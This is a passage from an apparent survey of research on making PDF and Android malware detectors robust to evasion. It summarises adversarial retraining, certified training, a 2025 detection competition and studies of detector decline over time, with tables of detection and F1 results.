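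All four detectors were SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, for which there is no general way to find the worst edit exactly. Tong and colleagues therefore attacked each detector, retrained it with the evasive examples added to its training data, and repeated the process. In the attacks on feature vectors, the simulated attacker could change any feature, but with a penalty that grew with the squared distance from the original vector. They tested the detectors with an automated attack on 100 real malicious documents. The table gives the percentage of these documents for which the attack failed against each detector.

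| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on vectors | Retrained on vectors, essential features fixed | Retrained on real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

Retraining on feature vectors helped the two structural detectors but left a large gap. For the numerical version of PDFRate, it worked slightly better than retraining on real files. The version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features withstood the attack without any retraining, so simplifying the features did as much as either form of retraining.

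Tong and colleagues closed most of the gap by preventing the simulated attacker from changing what they call conserved features, which cannot be changed individually without disabling the malware. They found eight among the 6,087 features of SL2013 and seven among the 961 of Hidost. This restriction made the perturbation set smaller but the detector more robust. A likely reason is that a detector trained against deletion of the script feature learns not to rely on it, even though a real attacker has to keep the script.

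Detectors retrained on real files were often vulnerable to other attacks. The files came from a single attack on just 40 malicious documents. In most cases, a second attack got every document past these detectors, while those retrained on vectors with fixed essential features stopped every document. Under a third attack, the numerical PDFRate retrained on real files stopped only 30% of documents, down from 96%, while the version retrained on vectors still stopped 100%. The simulated attacks used to retrain on vectors were less realistic but covered a wider range of changes.

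Retraining on feature vectors reduced accuracy on unaltered documents, mainly at low false-alarm rates. The AUC of the numerical PDFRate fell from above 99.9% to slightly below 99%, and its detection rate fell sharply at false-alarm rates below 1.5%. SL2013 kept an AUC above 99.9% when the essential features were held fixed.

### Certified training on the structure of PDF files

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues defined a perturbation set by edits to the document. A PDF is organised as a tree, and in their data the root can have up to 42 branches, such as those for pages and metadata. They counted the branches the attacker changes and allowed any insertions or deletions within them. Inserting pages can switch on up to 1,195 of the 3,514 features but still counts as changing one branch.

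Their classifier was a neural network, so sorting could not find the worst edit. Instead, they took the range of values each feature could have after an edit and calculated the possible range of values in each layer of the network. This gave an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and training minimised the ordinary loss plus this bound. For a linear SVM, sorting could find the worst insertions exactly, because the branches share no features. It would rank the branches by the total harmful weight of their missing features.

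The table shows the percentage of 3,416 malicious test documents whose labels Chen and colleagues could certify against each kind of edit. The last column allows insertions in all branches.

| Classifier | False alarms | One branch, deletions | One branch, insertions | Two branches, deletions | All branches, insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3 | 0 | 49.8 | 0 |
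| Network retrained on edited examples | 0.15% | 98.5 | 0 | 87.5 | 0 |
| Certified training, one branch | 0.56% | 99.7 | 91.9 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Certified training, one branch and all insertions | 1.89% | 99.0 | 99.0 | 58.6 | 89.0 |
| Monotone decision trees | 1.78% | 7.7 | 99.0 | 0 | 99.0 |

A zero means the researchers found no proof of robustness, not that every attack succeeds. The network retrained on edited examples withstood one type of insertion attack on 84.6% of the documents, although it had no certificate against insertions for any of them. The monotone trees' accuracy against insertions was close to the level their certificates could prove, but they had little certified protection against deletions.

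Certified training for edits to one branch kept accuracy at 99.74% but raised false alarms from 2 to 15 among 2,698 harmless test documents. At these rates, a mail system that scans a million harmless documents a day would have about 5,600 false alarms instead of 700. Covering insertions in all branches as well would raise the daily total to about 18,900.

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks outside the certified sets. An automated attack on real documents eventually got all the tested files past the classifier trained for one branch, but it needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with up to 133 for the ordinary network. Another attack got all 250 of its malicious documents past the classifier trained for one branch. The classifier that also covered insertions in all branches detected 50.8% of them, and the monotone trees detected 48.8%.

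Attacks on vectors can make a classifier seem weaker than it is. When an attacker could change features without limit, the networks withstood an average of only 0.62% of the attacks. After the researchers turned the altered vectors into documents, the average rose to 94.25%, largely because the changes had often broken the malware. Tests on vectors made Sec-SVM, by contrast, look stronger than it was against working apps.

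### The 2025 Android competition

A competition at the 2025 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning tested Android detectors against altered vectors, altered apps and changes over time. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the results and the detector that won the contest on altered vectors. The detectors were trained on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. In the two attack contests, a detector could raise false alarms on at most 1% of harmless apps.

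The table gives the percentage of malicious apps detected. The last column is the average F1 score over four successive test periods, without an attack.

| Detector | False alarms | No attack | 25 features altered | 100 features altered | Altered apps | F1 over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM (Drebin) | 0.36% | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 79.3 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 76.0 |
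| Sec-SVM | 0.44% | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 77.1 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 | 61.6 |
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 | 78.2 |

Sec-SVM was still much harder to evade than the plain SVM, and its detection rate without an attack was only two percentage points lower. But altering 25 features hid most malware from it. It also had no clear advantage over unprotected neural networks. One that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained detected 15.3% of the malware after 25 changes and 5.2% after 100, almost the same as Sec-SVM.

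DeepTrust, which has two neural networks trained on altered vectors, did far better than Sec-SVM. It uses them in sequence, and a single network decides each case. However, its false-alarm rate was more than twice that of Sec-SVM, so the comparison is uneven. One of the networks, used alone at Sec-SVM's false-alarm rate, detected 17.0% of malware after 25 changes and 4.3% after 100. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues attribute the gain from combining the networks to a less predictable decision, which makes it harder for an attacker to improve an app step by step. The gain does not prove that evasive versions are rare, and another search method might find more of them.

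Results on vectors can be a poor guide to results on apps. After 100 changes to the vector, Sec-SVM outperformed C-PCT, a neural network designed to keep its earlier correct predictions as it learns from new data, and C-PCT detected almost nothing. But C-PCT detected three times as many altered apps as Sec-SVM. DeepTrust did even better on altered apps, although it was not an official entry in that contest.

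The plain SVM had the best score over time. Sec-SVM's weight limits lowered the score by about two points, and SVM-CB scored lower still, although it restricts the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. So a linear model remained competitive under ordinary change, but limiting its weights did not help.

### Newer apps and unfamiliar edits

A larger test found much steeper declines over time. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of Android detector on 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. The average F1 score was 80.4% in the first month after training, but 26.7% over three years.

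In the setting most favourable to the attacker, 99.1% of malicious apps evaded the ordinary SVM and 98.2% evaded Sec-SVM, so Sec-SVM's limits on the weights made almost no difference against edits to working apps. The attacker could submit each app up to 20 times and saw only whether the detector flagged it.

McFadden and colleagues then retrained the detectors over 15 rounds on evasive apps, which were made either with a wide variety of edits or with an older attack that tends to repeat the same few. The table shows how many malicious apps evaded the retrained detectors when the attacker had full access to the detectors. The F1 scores are for unaltered apps, before and after retraining on varied edits.

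| Detector | Evasion, varied retraining | Evasion, narrow retraining | F1, first month | F1, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 81.7 → 73.7 | 25.8 → 25.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 78.7 → 60.8 | 24.7 → 32.2 |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 83.3 → 81.8 | 23.5 → 31.8 |
| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 62.4% | 80.4 → 74.8 | 26.7 → 29.5 |

After varied retraining, the linear detectors were about as hard to evade as the average detector. The older attack, which the retraining did not include, succeeded 10.1% of the time against the ordinary SVM and 9.3% against Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's limits on its weights helped considerably when the retraining examples covered a narrow range, but added little when they were varied. Sec-SVM also lost almost 18 points of F1 in the first month. The random forest, a combination of many decision trees, was harder to evade and lost only 1.5 points,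 so bounded linear models no longer offered the best balance of F1 and resistance to evasion.

Frequent updates can recover some of the accuracy lost over time. Adding 400 newly labelled apps each month raised the average three-year F1 score to 49.8%. But if the updates contained no evasive examples, they weakened the protection gained from earlier retraining, and evasion rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding newly generated evasive apps each month reduced evasion to 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0%. These evasion rates are probably too low, because the attacker kept the same strategy for three years while the detectors changed.

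Studies over longer periods also find that detectors become less accurate over time. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android apps, shows that long-term changes in malware reduce robustness and remain difficult even for methods that adapt to them. *TIF* (2025) is designed to learn patterns that stay useful over time. It trains detectors only on apps from 2014 and tests them on apps from as late as June 2025. Worst-case training does not guarantee robustness to such changes, because a designer cannot list features that do not yet exist.

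Even with known features, protection depends on which edits the training covered. In a separate experiment, McFadden and colleagues retrained the detectors with only half of the available edits. An attacker limited to the same half got an average of 8.7% of malicious apps past the detectors. When the attacker could also use the other half, the average rose to 91.3%.

All these edits only added features, so the monotone detectors of Herzog and colleagues would have withstood the unfamiliar ones too. Their perturbation set allows the attacker to add anything, not just make edits from a known list. The certified PDF classifiers also define the allowed edits by general rules, so their guarantees cover insertions that nobody has tried. Such broad rules lead to more missed malware or more false alarms.
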